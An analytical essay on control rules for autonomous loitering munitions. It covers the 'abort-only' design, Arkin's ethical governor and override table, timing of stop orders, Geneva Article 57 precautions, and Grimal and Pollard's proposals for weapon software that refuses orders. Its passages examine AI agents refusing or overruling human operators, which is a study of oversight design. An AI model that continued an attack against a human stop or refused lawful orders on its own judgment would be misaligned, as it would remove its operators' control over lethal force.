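# Autonomous weapons that may abort on their own judgment but never continue after a human stop

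## What the abort-only rule permits and forbids

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. Armed forces already use weapons that meet or nearly meet this definition, mostly missile defences and small aircraft that search for a target and crash into it. Most of them give a human some way to call off an attack. Some designs also let the software refuse or break off an attack that a human ordered. The abort-only rule combines these two powers and adds no others. The software may stop an attack on its own judgment, but it may never continue one after a human has said stop.

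Either the agent or the operator can stop an attack. The *agent* is the software that selects, tracks or engages targets and can decide to abort. It can run outside the drone, and *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software commanding a drone from elsewhere should also count as an autonomous weapon. The *operator* is the human with authority to order, permit or stop the attack. Treating the operator as one person is a large simplification, since CSIS counts three to six people behind a typical strike by one small piloted drone in Ukraine, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to engage. An *engagement* is one attack on one target, from the order to the weapon's effect.

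### One drone, one radar

Suppose an army wants to destroy an air-defence radar before its aircraft cross a valley. The radar travels on a truck, so the army knows little more than which valley it is in. The army sends a loitering munition, which *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) defines as an expendable uncrewed aircraft that can use its sensors to hover over, detect and crash into a target. An operator watches the drone's camera feed over a radio link.

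The drone is invented, but it resembles existing weapons. IAI's *HAROP* (2025), a brochure from the Israeli manufacturer, advertises nine hours of endurance, a camera seeker, remote human supervision and an attack that the operator can abort. The Harpy, an older IAI weapon, can home in on radar emissions without supervision. IAI also sells a 50-kilogram munition that has both kinds of seeker, like the drone in the valley, and offers it with either a "man in the loop" or fully autonomous operation.

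The engagement begins with the order. The operator marks out a search area, names the type of radar, sets a time limit and launches. If the search area includes a town that the agent's stored limits exclude, the agent can already decline to go. An *abort* is any ending of an engagement before its effect, whichever party decides it. A *refusal* is an abort by the agent of an engagement that the operator has ordered and still wants.

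The search comes next and may last hours. The drone circles while its radio seeker compares the signals it picks up with a stored list. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, regard this stage as the core difficulty with autonomous weapons because the surroundings trigger the attack, so the person who launched the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. So far, the operator has ordered an attack on a type of target rather than a specific one. During the search, the operator can move the search area or call the drone back. The agent can abandon the search, for instance because its navigation has drifted so far that it can no longer tell whether it is inside the area.

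Identification narrows the order to a specific object. The seeker finds a matching signal, the camera turns towards it, and the operator looks at the picture and says go or stop. This is also the agent's first chance to object to a particular target, for example if the signal matches but the camera shows a weather radar.

Suppose a drone is diving at a truck when a bus pulls up beside it. The operator can send a *stop order*, a human command to halt the engagement, and the agent controlling the drone can also break off by itself. The Harpy, a loitering weapon that homes on radar, already does something similar. Bode and Watts report that if the radar goes silent, the weapon can abort by itself and return to its loitering pattern. This is hardly a refusal, because the Harpy has lost the signal it was homing on and there is no disagreement with the operator. The abort-only rule covers the more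 awkward case in which the agent has the target in view and could hit it, the operator still wants it hit, and the agent breaks off anyway.

The *point of no return* comes last, and after it no command can prevent the weapon's effect. IAI said of its Mini Harpy, in a statement that Janes reported, that operators keep control "up to the last moment" and can cease the attack at any stage. But there has to be a last moment, and it comes sooner for the operator than for the agent. Suppose, for illustration, that the picture reaches the operator half a second late, the operator needs a second to react, the command takes half a second to travel back, and the airframe needs two seconds to pull out of its dive. The operator can then act only on what happened at least four seconds before impact. The agent doesn't have to wait for the link, so it can act on what happened a little over two seconds before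 impact. For nearly two seconds, then, only the agent can respond to a new arrival, and after that nobody can.

The army does not necessarily lose a drone when an attack is aborted. Bode and Watts quote IAI's description of the Harop, in which the operator can call off one attack and then attack again with the same munition. Under the abort-only rule, a new human order to attack starts a new engagement. The rule alone does not specify who may give that order, or whether a weapon that aborted on its own judgment may start again without one. A full specification must cover both, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin's override table is one attempt to do so.

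### The four combinations

At any moment before the point of no return, the human's decision and the weapon's are each either go or stop, which gives four combinations. The table shows what happens in each under the abort-only rule and three other arrangements.

| Operator | Agent | Abort-only rule | Agent always obeys | Only the human can stop | Agent may also continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
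| Go | Go | Attack | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Go | Stop | No attack | Attack | Attack | No attack |
| Stop | Go | No attack | No attack | No attack | Attack |
| Stop | Stop | No attack | No attack | No attack | No attack |

In the top and bottom rows, the operator and the agent agree, so the outcome is the same under every rule. The rules differ only in the two middle rows, where the operator and the agent disagree. Under the abort-only rule, the drone strikes only if both choose "go", so both disagreements end without an attack. This puts neither the human nor the machine above the other, because a "stop" from either overrides a "go" from the other.

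An agent that always obeys cannot act on its own judgment. If the operator orders a strike and the agent judges the target to be a weather radar, the drone still hits it. The agent might be able to flash a warning first, which could change the operator's mind, but it cannot abort the strike itself.

When only the human can stop an attack, the agent picks the target and attacks it, and the operator can do nothing except call off the attack. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini place this fourth of five levels of control, which run from full human control to none. They think it might be acceptable for defending occupied sites and vehicles, and give as examples the American Phalanx, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS, which all shoot down incoming projectiles. This arrangement looks identical to the obedient agent in the table, but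 if the operator says nothing, the obedient agent waits for an order, while an agent that only a human can stop goes ahead with the attack.

The last column belongs to an agent that may refuse, as under the abort-only rule, and may also carry on when it judges a stop order to be mistaken. Its verdict settles all four rows, and the stop order becomes advice. Say the operator sees a blurred shape, takes the radar truck for an ambulance and sends a stop. The agent has a clear view of the truck, and the radar is about to guide a missile onto a friendly aircraft. This agent would continue its dive. Under the abort-only rule it has to pull out, even if it is right and even if the aircraft is then lost. (A model called the off-switch game, in which a robot chooses between acting, waiting for a human's decision and switching itself off, is one way of working out what that restriction costs.)

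A weapon can *bypass* its operator either by continuing against a stop order or by acting without waiting for the operator. The abort-only rule forbids the first outright. Whether a design may do the second depends on how closely the human supervises, which the rule leaves open.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human supervision of a weapon is usually described as in, on or out of "the loop", meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding and attacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) takes the American definitions from directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human has selected. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can select and engage targets by itself, but an operator monitors it and can halt it. With the human *out* of the loop, the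 weapon selects and engages targets after activation with no further human intervention. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

The drone in the valley can be set to work in any of these three ways. With the operator in the loop, it finds the radar, shows the operator the picture and circles until the operator picks the target. With the operator on the loop, it signals that it has found the radar and dives unless the operator objects. With the operator out of the loop, it dives without waiting for a response, and the operator may not know about the attack until after the strike.

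Writers on these weapons use "in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently. Bode and Watts reproduce a scale on which a human who approves a target found by the machine is *on* the loop, but the same study describes munitions that makers advertise as having a human *in* the loop when operators must likewise authorise strikes on system-designated targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains more broadly that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Anyone specifying a scheme would do better to state what the operator's silence means. If silence means stop, the drone needs human approval for each target, but if it means go, a distracted operator has in effect approved the target.

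The abort-only rule can apply whether a human is in, on or out of the loop, but its effect differs. With a human in the loop, an attack needs deliberate approval from both the human and the agent. With a human on the loop, it needs the agent's approval and the absence of a human objection, which is a weaker requirement. With humans out of the loop, nobody can send a stop order, so only the agent's power to abort remains. The on-the-loop setting may become more common. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

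### Wrongful engagements, wrongful aborts and who makes them

A *wrongful engagement* is an attack that, given the facts, should not have happened, such as a strike on a weather radar mistaken for a military one. A *wrongful abort* is the abort of an attack that was lawful and needed, such as turning away from a military radar while it guides a missile onto an aircraft. People can die from wrongful aborts too.

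Both definitions depend on the facts, regardless of what anyone knew or intended at the time. The official American term, "unintended engagement", depends on intention. As the Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 version of the directive, it means damage to persons or objects that the operators "did not intend to be the targets", including unacceptable collateral damage. If the operator mistakes the weather radar for a military one and orders the strike, the engagement is wrongful even though the drone hits the intended target. The agent's refusal is meant to catch this kind of mistake, where the intention itself is wrong. "Wrongful" does not imply blame, since a careful operator with inaccurate information can order a wrongful engagement.

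The definitions also do not cover attacks that are lawful but no longer needed, for example because the aircraft have taken another route. Aborting such an attack is not wrongful.

The abort-only rule is worth considering only because both the operator and the agent can make mistakes. If the operator never made one, every refusal by the agent would be an error, and an agent that always obeyed would be the better design. An agent that never made mistakes ought to be free to continue after a stop order it disagreed with, since the order would be wrong.

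Operators have a limited and delayed view of events, often work under time pressure, and sometimes have to watch several weapons. Bode and Watts cite a claim by the Polish manufacturer WB Group that one person can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once, and they warn that such an operator may have only moments, or no time at all, to review a target. Operators are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. This matters in the case of the drone in the valley because the operator first learns of the radar from the agent.

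The agent has weaknesses too. It compares sensor readings with a stored profile, and Bode and Watts point out that a profile can only approximate what its user wants to hit. Clutter, bad weather and decoys all degrade the match. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that, in tests designed to fool it, deep-learning image-recognition software has made bizarre errors that a person would easily have avoided. They want human control to act as a fail-safe against such malfunctions. The abort-only rule keeps that fail-safe and adds a second by letting the agent abort an attack that the human has not stopped. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the congressional watchdog GAO questioned ten officials on ten military AI projects, and six replied that their teams had identified risks in operational use. This gives only a rough idea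 of how builders see the problem, since an identified risk is not a recorded failure and not all ten projects were weapons.

The operator and agent can also make a *shared error*, a mistake that both make because they rely on the same data or assumptions. If the army's database lists the weather radar as a military one, the agent finds a match, the operator confirms it against the same database, and neither aborts. This case is the top row of the table, where all four arrangements end in an attack.

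## Writing the table of who may stop, permit and resume

The four combinations of go and stop determine what happens at one moment, but not whether anyone can overrule a refusal, how long a stop lasts or who can lift it. Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech worked on some of these questions in a three-year project for the US Army Research Office. Their design differs from the abort-only rule in only one row of the table, so it is a good starting point.

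### Arkin's override table

Arkin's design includes an *ethical governor*, software that checks each proposed use of force before the weapon carries it out. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a bolt-on component between the robot's controller and its actuators. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as that the target is close to a medical facility, and checks them against lists of prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when it may fire. The obligations come only from the rules of engagement and describe what the mission requires the weapon to attack. The weapon may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, so it may not fire on a lawful target that the mission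 doesn't require it to attack. The governor must also find a way of attacking that keeps collateral damage in proportion. It repeats the check on every software cycle, so it can grant permission and withdraw it a moment later.

A separate component, the *responsibility advisor*, interacts with the people in charge. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) explains that before a mission the operator must read and accept each obligation and then type a name to take responsibility. During the mission, the advisor manages overrides. The governor sets permission to fire to true or false, and an override reverses that value. This operation is an exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The table below compares Arkin's results with those of a system in which an override can only stop an attack.

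| Governor's setting | Operator | Arkin's table (exclusive OR) | Override can only stop (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No override | No fire | No fire |
| Do not fire | Override | Fire | No fire |
| Fire | No override | Fire | Fire |
| Fire | Override | No fire | No fire |

The last column shows the abort-only rule, under which the weapon fires only if both the governor and the operator permit it (a logical AND). Here the operator permits an attack by not objecting, as with a human on the loop.

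Arkin and his co-authors make it far easier to stop an attack than to force one. A single operator can stop the weapon from the console, for any reason and without going through an explanation first. Forcing an attack the governor has refused requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The operator must also read and tick off each prohibition the attack might violate. The system then reports the override to legal counsel, and Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he hoped this would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks.

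The two-person requirement adapts an older Pentagon safety precept. The current version, in the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), calls for two independent messages in the right order before any weapon fires, but the same operator can send both. This protects against an accidental command, and Arkin's two-person version also offers some protection against one person's bad judgment.

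Even with these safeguards, Arkin and colleagues generally advise against forcing the system to carry out an attack it has refused, and they suggest that it may be wise to leave out the power to do so. If nobody can force the system to fire, it "can only err on the side of not firing". The two columns differ only in the row for this power, so removing it from Arkin's design gives the abort-only rule.

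The claim about erring is too strong, though. Without that power, no *override* can cause a wrongful engagement, but the governor can still permit one and the operator can fail to stop it. The 2012 paper concedes that the governor depends on telling targets apart accurately, which was beyond the state of the art in most situations. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that Arkin's case studies supplied the governor with this information. There is even less evidence for the overrides. In the 2009 feasibility experiment, an experimenter posing as a naive user went through the briefings for two missions, and the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions, but nobody tried to override anything.

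### How two stops can add up to a go

Suppose a builder programs the exclusive OR exactly as it appears in Arkin's table. The drone is diving at the radar truck, with the governor's permission, when the bus pulls up. The operator sees the bus and presses override, which should turn "fire" into "do not fire". But the governor has also detected the bus and withdraws its permission in the same cycle. The override now turns "do not fire" into "fire", so the drone has permission to hit the bus even though the operator and the governor both acted to stop the attack.

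The two events can happen several seconds apart. If the override stays on, the operator's stop works at first but becomes permission to fire as soon as the governor's verdict changes.

In Arkin's design, the two-person requirement guards against this. Forcing a refused attack takes two coded authorisations, so one operator's press cannot make the drone fire. This protection comes from the authorisation procedure, not the exclusive OR, so a builder who copies the table without the procedure loses it.

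The procedure doesn't help with the opposite fault. If two people have properly authorised an attack that the governor refused, and the governor then permits it on clearer information, the exclusive OR reverses the new permission. The drone holds its fire although both the people and the governor now permit the attack. This fault is the less frightening of the two, but it causes a wrongful abort if the radar is guiding a missile at the time.

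Both faults arise because the meaning of the override depends on the governor's setting when the command takes effect. The remedy is to give every command a fixed meaning. Let G be the governor's permission, S a stop from the operator and K a two-person authorisation to attack despite a refusal. If a stop beats everything else, Arkin's rules become:

fire = (G or K) and not S

Removing K leaves the abort-only rule:

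fire = G and not S

The stop button now stops the weapon whatever the governor is doing, and pressing it twice has the same effect as pressing it once.

Keeping the word "override" out of specifications would also help. The American definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) quotes, refers to systems that let operators "override operation of the weapon system". On its own, that phrase could mean stopping an attack or forcing one.

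### Whether anyone can overrule a refusal

Under the abort-only rule, a refusal ends the engagement. The operator can still order another attack on the same target, so the designer has to decide whether the agent may refuse again.

The practical argument for letting humans overrule the agent is that it will often be wrong. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, objects that the world contains more situations than any program can handle, and thinks the governor could become a "choke" that blocks a wide range of legitimate attacks and leaves the weapon useless to an army. If the agent refuses every truck parked near a building, its operators may well switch the whole check off unless the designer gives them a way to overrule it.

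Arkin's own argument for an override is narrower. It draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that a soldier or statesman facing an "imminent catastrophe" might have to break the rules of war and bear the guilt for it. Arkin and his co-authors would let only humans make that decision. But an argument about extreme emergencies would hardly cover one radar in one valley, where the army could delay its aircraft.

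The case against overruling is that it reopens the path to the attacks that the agent exists to prevent. A second signature is also a weaker check than it looks. The operator and the superior may be watching the same video feed and relying on the same database, in which case they can easily make a shared error. And if the superior wants the attack, the operator may find it hard to withhold the other code. (Soldiers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, but that doesn't make it easy.)

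A final refusal is less of a setback if the army has another weapon nearby. Arkin's group treat a robot as an extension of the soldier once people have overruled its refusal, and those people take on all the responsibility. An army can get much the same result by sending a weapon that a person aims directly. For a robot under direct control, Arkin's group suggest a "two-trigger" pull, in which the system first displays a warning about any apparent violation and only then lets the operator fire. The system can warn the operator but can no longer prevent the attack.

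The right response to a refusal also depends on the reason for it. If the agent refuses because the picture is blurred, it can fly round for a better look. The 2012 paper suggests something similar for targets that fall below the governor's certainty threshold. If the agent refuses because its map is out of date, somebody should correct the map. Neither case requires giving anyone the power to force the attack.

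For the drone in the valley, nobody should be able to force an attack that the agent has refused, but two people should be able to correct a fact the agent relied on and issue a new order. The agent would then run all its checks again. This power is weaker than Arkin's override, which lets people remove the prohibition itself. Two people set on an attack could still abuse it by redrawing the boundary of a town, so the automatic report to the lawyers is worth keeping.

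### How long a stop lasts and who can lift it

A stop could cancel only the current dive, or it could stay in force until somebody lifts it. Canceling only the dive returns the drone to its mission sooner, and nobody has to remember to release the stop. But the agent keeps looking for targets after it pulls up. With the operator on the loop, the agent may attack unless the operator objects, so the drone could find the same radar truck a few seconds later and dive again while the operator was still explaining the first stop to the commander. Even if the second dive technically counted as a new engagement, the agent would in effect have continued after a human stop.

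A stop should therefore stay in force until a human lifts it. If the operator is busy or the link is poor, the drone may circle until its fuel runs out. But if the stop expired automatically, the attack could go ahead without a human deciding that it should.

Permission to attack, unlike a stop, should expire. The US Department of Defense suggests considering a "time of validity" for all safety-significant commands. A time limit makes sense for permission, because an approval based on a picture from ten minutes ago may no longer fit the scene. But if a stop expired in the same way, the weapon could resume by itself.

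The drone also has to put commands in the right order. Suppose the operator sends a go, sees the bus and sends a stop, but the radio delivers the stop first. If the drone always obeys the latest message to arrive, the old go cancels the newer stop. The Pentagon guide recommends processing commands in the correct sequence, and numbering them is a simple way to do this. The drone then discards any go with a lower number than the last stop.

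Army MWR's *Range Rules*, for a range at the US Army's Fort Moore, offer a sensible model for deciding who can lift a stop. Anyone can call a cease-fire, which stops all firing immediately. Everyone then waits for instructions from the range safety officer, who is in charge of what happens next. The comparison is limited, because an unnecessary cease-fire on a range wastes a few minutes, while an unnecessary stop in the valley could lead to the loss of an aircraft.

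The operator who sent the stop is an obvious choice to lift it because they know the reason for it, but they may have gone off shift, or may have pressed the button by accident and be too embarrassed to say so. Giving the job to the commander avoids both problems, provided that the commander asks why the operator sent the stop. Resuming then takes a second person, while stopping takes only one, the same imbalance that Arkin built into his overrides.

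Lifting a stop could revive the old order or merely allow a new one. Reviving the old order is faster, and if the operator stopped the attack by mistake, nothing about the target has changed. In most other cases something has changed, or the operator would not have sent the stop. The Pentagon guide recommends treating an unmanned system as unsafe until someone has verified that it is in a safe state, and an old approval was not based on the present scene. If the operator is on the loop and the drone treats silence as permission, lifting the stop could by itself start the attack. So lifting a stop should only return the drone to its search, and the next attack should require a new order that names the target.

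### Several operators and several drones

Strikes usually involve several people, and two of them could easily disagree. CSIS counted three to six people behind one small drone in Ukraine. The Pentagon guide recommends that a platform obey one authorised controller at a time and says that designers may need to specify a hierarchy. When one operator hands over to another, the outgoing operator keeps control until the incoming one confirms receiving all the necessary data, so that exactly one person is steering the drone throughout the handover.

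However, a strict hierarchy works badly for stops. If only the controlling operator can stop an attack, an engineer who notices the bus on a second screen has to persuade the operator first, and the operator may have only a second or so to react. The same guide suggests considering letting several operators cease fire during range testing and training. In Musandu's design, if the information about a target triggers more than one of the weapon's rules (a "key clash"), the system cancels any action it has not yet carried out and waits for fresh information. The same principle would work for two operators who disagree, since their disagreement would end without an attack.

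Giving more people the power to stop the drone raises the chance that someone will wrongly stop a needed attack. If five people have that power and each has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly using it, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 percent. Extending the power to everyone who can see the video feed would probably be a mistake. It seems reasonable to let the operator, the commander and the engineer send a stop, and to accept a go only from the operator in control.

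The last choice is how much a stop covers. A stop that covers one target lets the drone attack others, which is useful if a bus has parked beside one radar truck and another stands alone in a field. But the agent may lose track of the first truck, find it again and report it as a new target. A stop that covers the whole mission avoids this. A stop that covers the whole fleet makes sense if the fault is in something all the drones share, such as a database that lists weather radars as military.

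An operator with a second to react can't be expected to choose from a menu. One press should stop every attack by that drone, and a separate command can stop the whole fleet. The Pentagon guide adds that operators must be able to abort an individual vehicle if it fails to respond to a command sent to its group. It also recommends that an abort command identify which functions it covers. This matters for aircraft, which should stop attacking but keep flying.

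The agent's authority should be narrower. It may abort its own attack but not stop other drones, because otherwise one dirty camera lens might ground the fleet. It should report why it aborted and leave any wider stop to the humans.

### The completed table for the drone

All these choices concern what happens after launch. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment throughout the engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. This table therefore starts before launch, to include the decisions that make a stop more or less likely. The 60-second limit is only an illustration.

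| Decision | Who may make it | What it requires | What it covers and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the search area, target type and time limit | Commander | Operator reads and accepts each limit before launch | The mission, until the time limit |
| Permit an attack | Operator in control | A look at the current picture | One named target, for 60 seconds |
| Stop | Operator, commander or engineer | One press, with no reason given | All attacks by this drone, until lifted |
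| Stop the fleet | Operator or commander | A separate command | All drones, until lifted |
| Refuse or abort | Agent | A report of the reason | The current engagement |
| Force a refused attack | Nobody | Not available | Not available |
| Correct a fact behind a refusal | Operator and commander together | Two codes and a report to the lawyers | That fact only; the agent checks everything again |
| Lift a stop | Commander | Asking why the stop was sent | Returns the drone to its search |
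| Attack after a stop has been lifted | Operator in control | A new order, and the agent's agreement | A new engagement |
| Continue against a stop | Nobody | Not available | Not available |

In the bus example, the operator has approved the attack, and the drone is ten seconds from impact when the bus pulls up beside the truck. With the delays assumed earlier, the operator's stop reaches the drone two seconds later. The agent also takes two seconds to recognise the bus, so it withdraws its permission at the same moment. A bare exclusive OR would then give the drone permission to continue. Under this table, either decision is enough to end the attack, and the remaining eight seconds give the drone time to pull out of its dive.

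Half a minute later the bus drives away. The agent no longer objects, but the operator's stop is still in force, so the drone circles. A delayed copy of the original go then arrives, and the drone discards it because its number is lower than the stop's. The commander asks the operator about the stop, hears about the bus and lifts the stop. The drone goes back to searching and finds the truck again. The operator checks a new picture and gives a new order, and the agent agrees. The drone attacks the truck about two minutes later than planned.

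In another version of the mission there is no bus, and the aircraft will enter the valley in six minutes. The agent refuses the attack because its map puts the truck inside the town it must avoid, but the operator is sure the truck is outside. Under Arkin's rules, the operator and the commander could enter their codes and force the attack. Here they compare the map with a recent aerial photograph, find that the boundary is wrong and correct it together, which takes four minutes. The operator gives a new order, and the agent starts its checks from the beginning.

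This time the truck passes the map check, but on camera it looks more like a weather radar than a military one, so the agent refuses again. The operator and the commander have no better picture to give it and cannot force the attack. They have two minutes to turn the aircraft back or find a weapon that a person can aim.

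## Settling whether law and command allow a weapon to refuse

In the last example, the operator and the commander both want the radar destroyed, but their drone won't attack it. Before an army builds such a weapon, it needs to know whether the law of war permits or even requires this behaviour, and whether it can work within a chain of command. The law is fairly permissive, and most of the difficulty is with command.

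### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions required in an attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Under Article 57(2)(b), the attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A bus beside the radar truck doesn't automatically make the attack unlawful. The attack probably would be unlawful if the bus were full and the army could wait five minutes. The answer is less clear if the radar is about to guide a missile onto an aircraft carrying a hundred soldiers.

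The United States has not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the duty to cancel as customary law, which binds every state. In the ICRC's version, each side must do "everything feasible" to cancel. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, a 2021 law article by Grimal and Pollard, takes the usual meaning of "feasible" from a treaty on mines: whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, given humanitarian and military considerations. Under that definition, nobody has to recall a drone that has passed its point of no return.

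Article 57(2)(b) doesn't specify who must cancel an attack, whereas the planning rule just before it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The duty still doesn't fall on the weapon, because treaties bind states and courts try people. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* takes this view and adds that an inanimate object could not assume an obligation.

A harder problem is that the article leaves open to whom the unlawfulness must become apparent. Suppose the drone's camera has picked up the bus but the picture hasn't yet reached the operator. On a narrow reading, the duty has not arisen because no human knows about the bus. An army would then benefit from keeping its operators ignorant. It seems more sensible to read the duty to cancel together with the duty to take feasible precautions. On that reading, an army that can reliably let the agent act on what its sensors detect ought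 to do so. During the nearly two seconds of the dive when only the agent can still respond, the army can comply with Article 57 only if the agent aborts.

This is the best legal argument for letting the agent abort, but it depends on the agent being reliable, because software that routinely misidentifies vehicles is not a feasible precaution.

The ban on continuing after a human stop raises fewer legal problems. Article 57 can require an army to break off an attack but never to complete one, so a drone that stops attacking on the operator's order doesn't breach the article, even if the operator was wrong.

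### Orders that a soldier must refuse

Soldiers have a separate duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, and obeying one is no defence at a later trial. An order is manifestly unlawful only if a person of ordinary understanding would immediately recognise it as criminal, as with an order to shoot prisoners. Soldiers are expected to obey all other orders, and Grimal and Pollard note that disobeying a lawful command in the British forces carries up to ten years in prison.

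An order to attack a truck that might be a weather radar falls well short of triggering the duty to refuse. A human pilot who refused it could not cite that duty and might face a court martial. If the agent's authority to refuse rested on this duty alone, the agent would almost never use it. Article 57 is the better foundation because it covers ordinary mistakes of fact, which sensors might detect.

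The duty to disobey doesn't apply directly to a machine either, because it depends on what a soldier knew or should have known and on the threat of punishment. Grimal and Pollard argue that an autonomous weapon must disobey whenever a human soldier must. This overstates current law, but it has a good practical basis. An army that replaces a pilot with software also removes somebody who could have refused to bomb a hospital. The remaining people may be too far away, or too dependent on the software, to notice what they are being asked to do.

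National standards also differ, so programmers in different countries would write different refusal rules. Grimal and Pollard compare two officers who objected to the Iraq war. Ehren Watada, an American lieutenant, refused to deploy in 2006. A court rejected his argument, and he left the army with the worst administrative discharge an officer can receive. A German major refused to work on a software project that might have supported the war, and in 2005 a court acquitted him on the grounds of freedom of conscience. German soldiers may also disregard orders that violate human dignity or are of no use for service. A programmer could hardly turn the major's defence into code, because an agent has no conscience to protect.

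### Mines that become harmless by themselves

For more than a century, states have required some weapons to disable themselves. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 bans unanchored contact mines at sea unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must do so once they have missed.

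A 1996 protocol on landmines added numerical limits for anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 percent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, usually by running down a battery, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail in at most one case in a hundred, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with few submunitions from its ban if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect a single target and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms.

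These rules show that the law can require a weapon to stop without a human command. They limit only the dangerous failure, in which a mine stays active too long. A mine that stops working a week early breaks no rule, though its owner loses the use of it. The abort-only rule has the same bias towards stopping.

But none of these weapons exercises judgment. A timer or a broken cable makes the 1907 mine harmless, and by then no one is still commanding it to explode. The mine rules are therefore a good precedent for a drone that aborts when its radio link fails, but a weak one for a drone that refuses to strike a target while its operator is still directing it there.

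### Grimal and Pollard's case for robot refusal

Grimal and Pollard want to close that gap. They begin with the commander's duty to take feasible precautions. If a commander has a weapon that can check for civilians just before impact, using a cruder one would be unlawful in some attacks because it would cause more civilian harm. They accept that a commander with only a few of these weapons may save them for a more crowded place. The check is of little use unless the weapon can act on a bad result, so a weapon that can assess a target must also be able to call off the attack. One of their examples is a ballistic missile that finds its target next to a hospital and withdraws or destroys itself.

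This argument shows only that somebody must be able to act on a bad result. When there is time, the operator could do so after a warning. The agent needs its own power to abort only when a warning would come too late or the operator is likely to ignore it.

Their proposed test has four steps, which the agent repeats for as long as the order is in force.

| Step | What the agent checks or does | In the valley |
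|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the order authentic? | The go carries the operator's code |
| 2 | Is the target military, is the expected civilian harm proportionate, and has the attacker taken practicable precautions? | The truck carries a military radar, and the road is empty |
| 3 | Does the order fit the customs of war, treaties, military manuals and rules of engagement? | The truck is outside the excluded town |
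| 4 | Refuse, or let the order proceed and keep checking | The drone dives, and a bus appears |

If the order fails a check, the agent can refuse in three ways. In a *passive* refusal, it reports the problem to the person who gave the order and accepts a similar order. In an *active* refusal, it rejects the order at once but still accepts similar orders later. In a *preventative* refusal, it rejects the order and also blocks similar ones. The table of authorities for the drone in the valley uses active refusal. Preventative refusal would give the agent power over attacks that nobody has ordered yet, which is far more than the abort-only rule needs.

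A builder should not copy the published flow chart. Its proportionality box has the agent refuse if the *value of the target* is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. Under the legal test, the agent should refuse if the *civilian harm* is excessive in relation to that advantage. The surrounding text makes the intention clear, so this is presumably a drafting slip, but software that followed the chart literally could attack when it should stop, as it could with Arkin's exclusive OR.

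Their most extreme scenario is a nuclear launch. Two nuclear powers are at war, and the president of one orders a strike. The order reaches a submarine commander and a general in charge of other launch sites, and then all communications fail. One crew might launch while the other refuses, and nobody can recall the order. Grimal and Pollard would have an agent check the order at the launch site, or preferably much earlier. The agent might even be inside the "football", the case that American presidents use to authorise a launch. It would refuse if the target appeared to be the civilian population. It would also hold the launch if a less destructive attack could achieve a similar result, at least until it had more information.

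Grimal and Pollard retreat from this case for nuclear weapons. There they recommend only passive refusal, which they compare to a gut feeling, so that strategic decisions stay with humans. The agent therefore has the least power to refuse where a wrongful engagement would be worst. They have reasons for this limit, since a false refusal could undermine deterrence and states would be unlikely to buy the system. But if humans should make the final decision on a nuclear strike, Grimal and Pollard need to explain why a machine should make it on a strike against a single truck. The best explanation is probably that a submarine commander has time to think about a warning, while an operator whose drone is four seconds from impact does not.

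### Refusing lawful orders

Grimal and Pollard go further than the law requires. They would have the agent reject even a lawful order if "human error is in evidence". They use "error" broadly, so the agent would look for signs that revenge, fear or self-preservation had influenced the order. It would also check the order against national policy and best practice.

It makes sense for a weapon to refuse an order because of a factual error. If the operator orders an attack on a radar but enters the coordinates of an empty field, the attack may be lawful, but it isn't the one the operator wants. The weapon can check for this error by comparing the target named in the order with the coordinates given.

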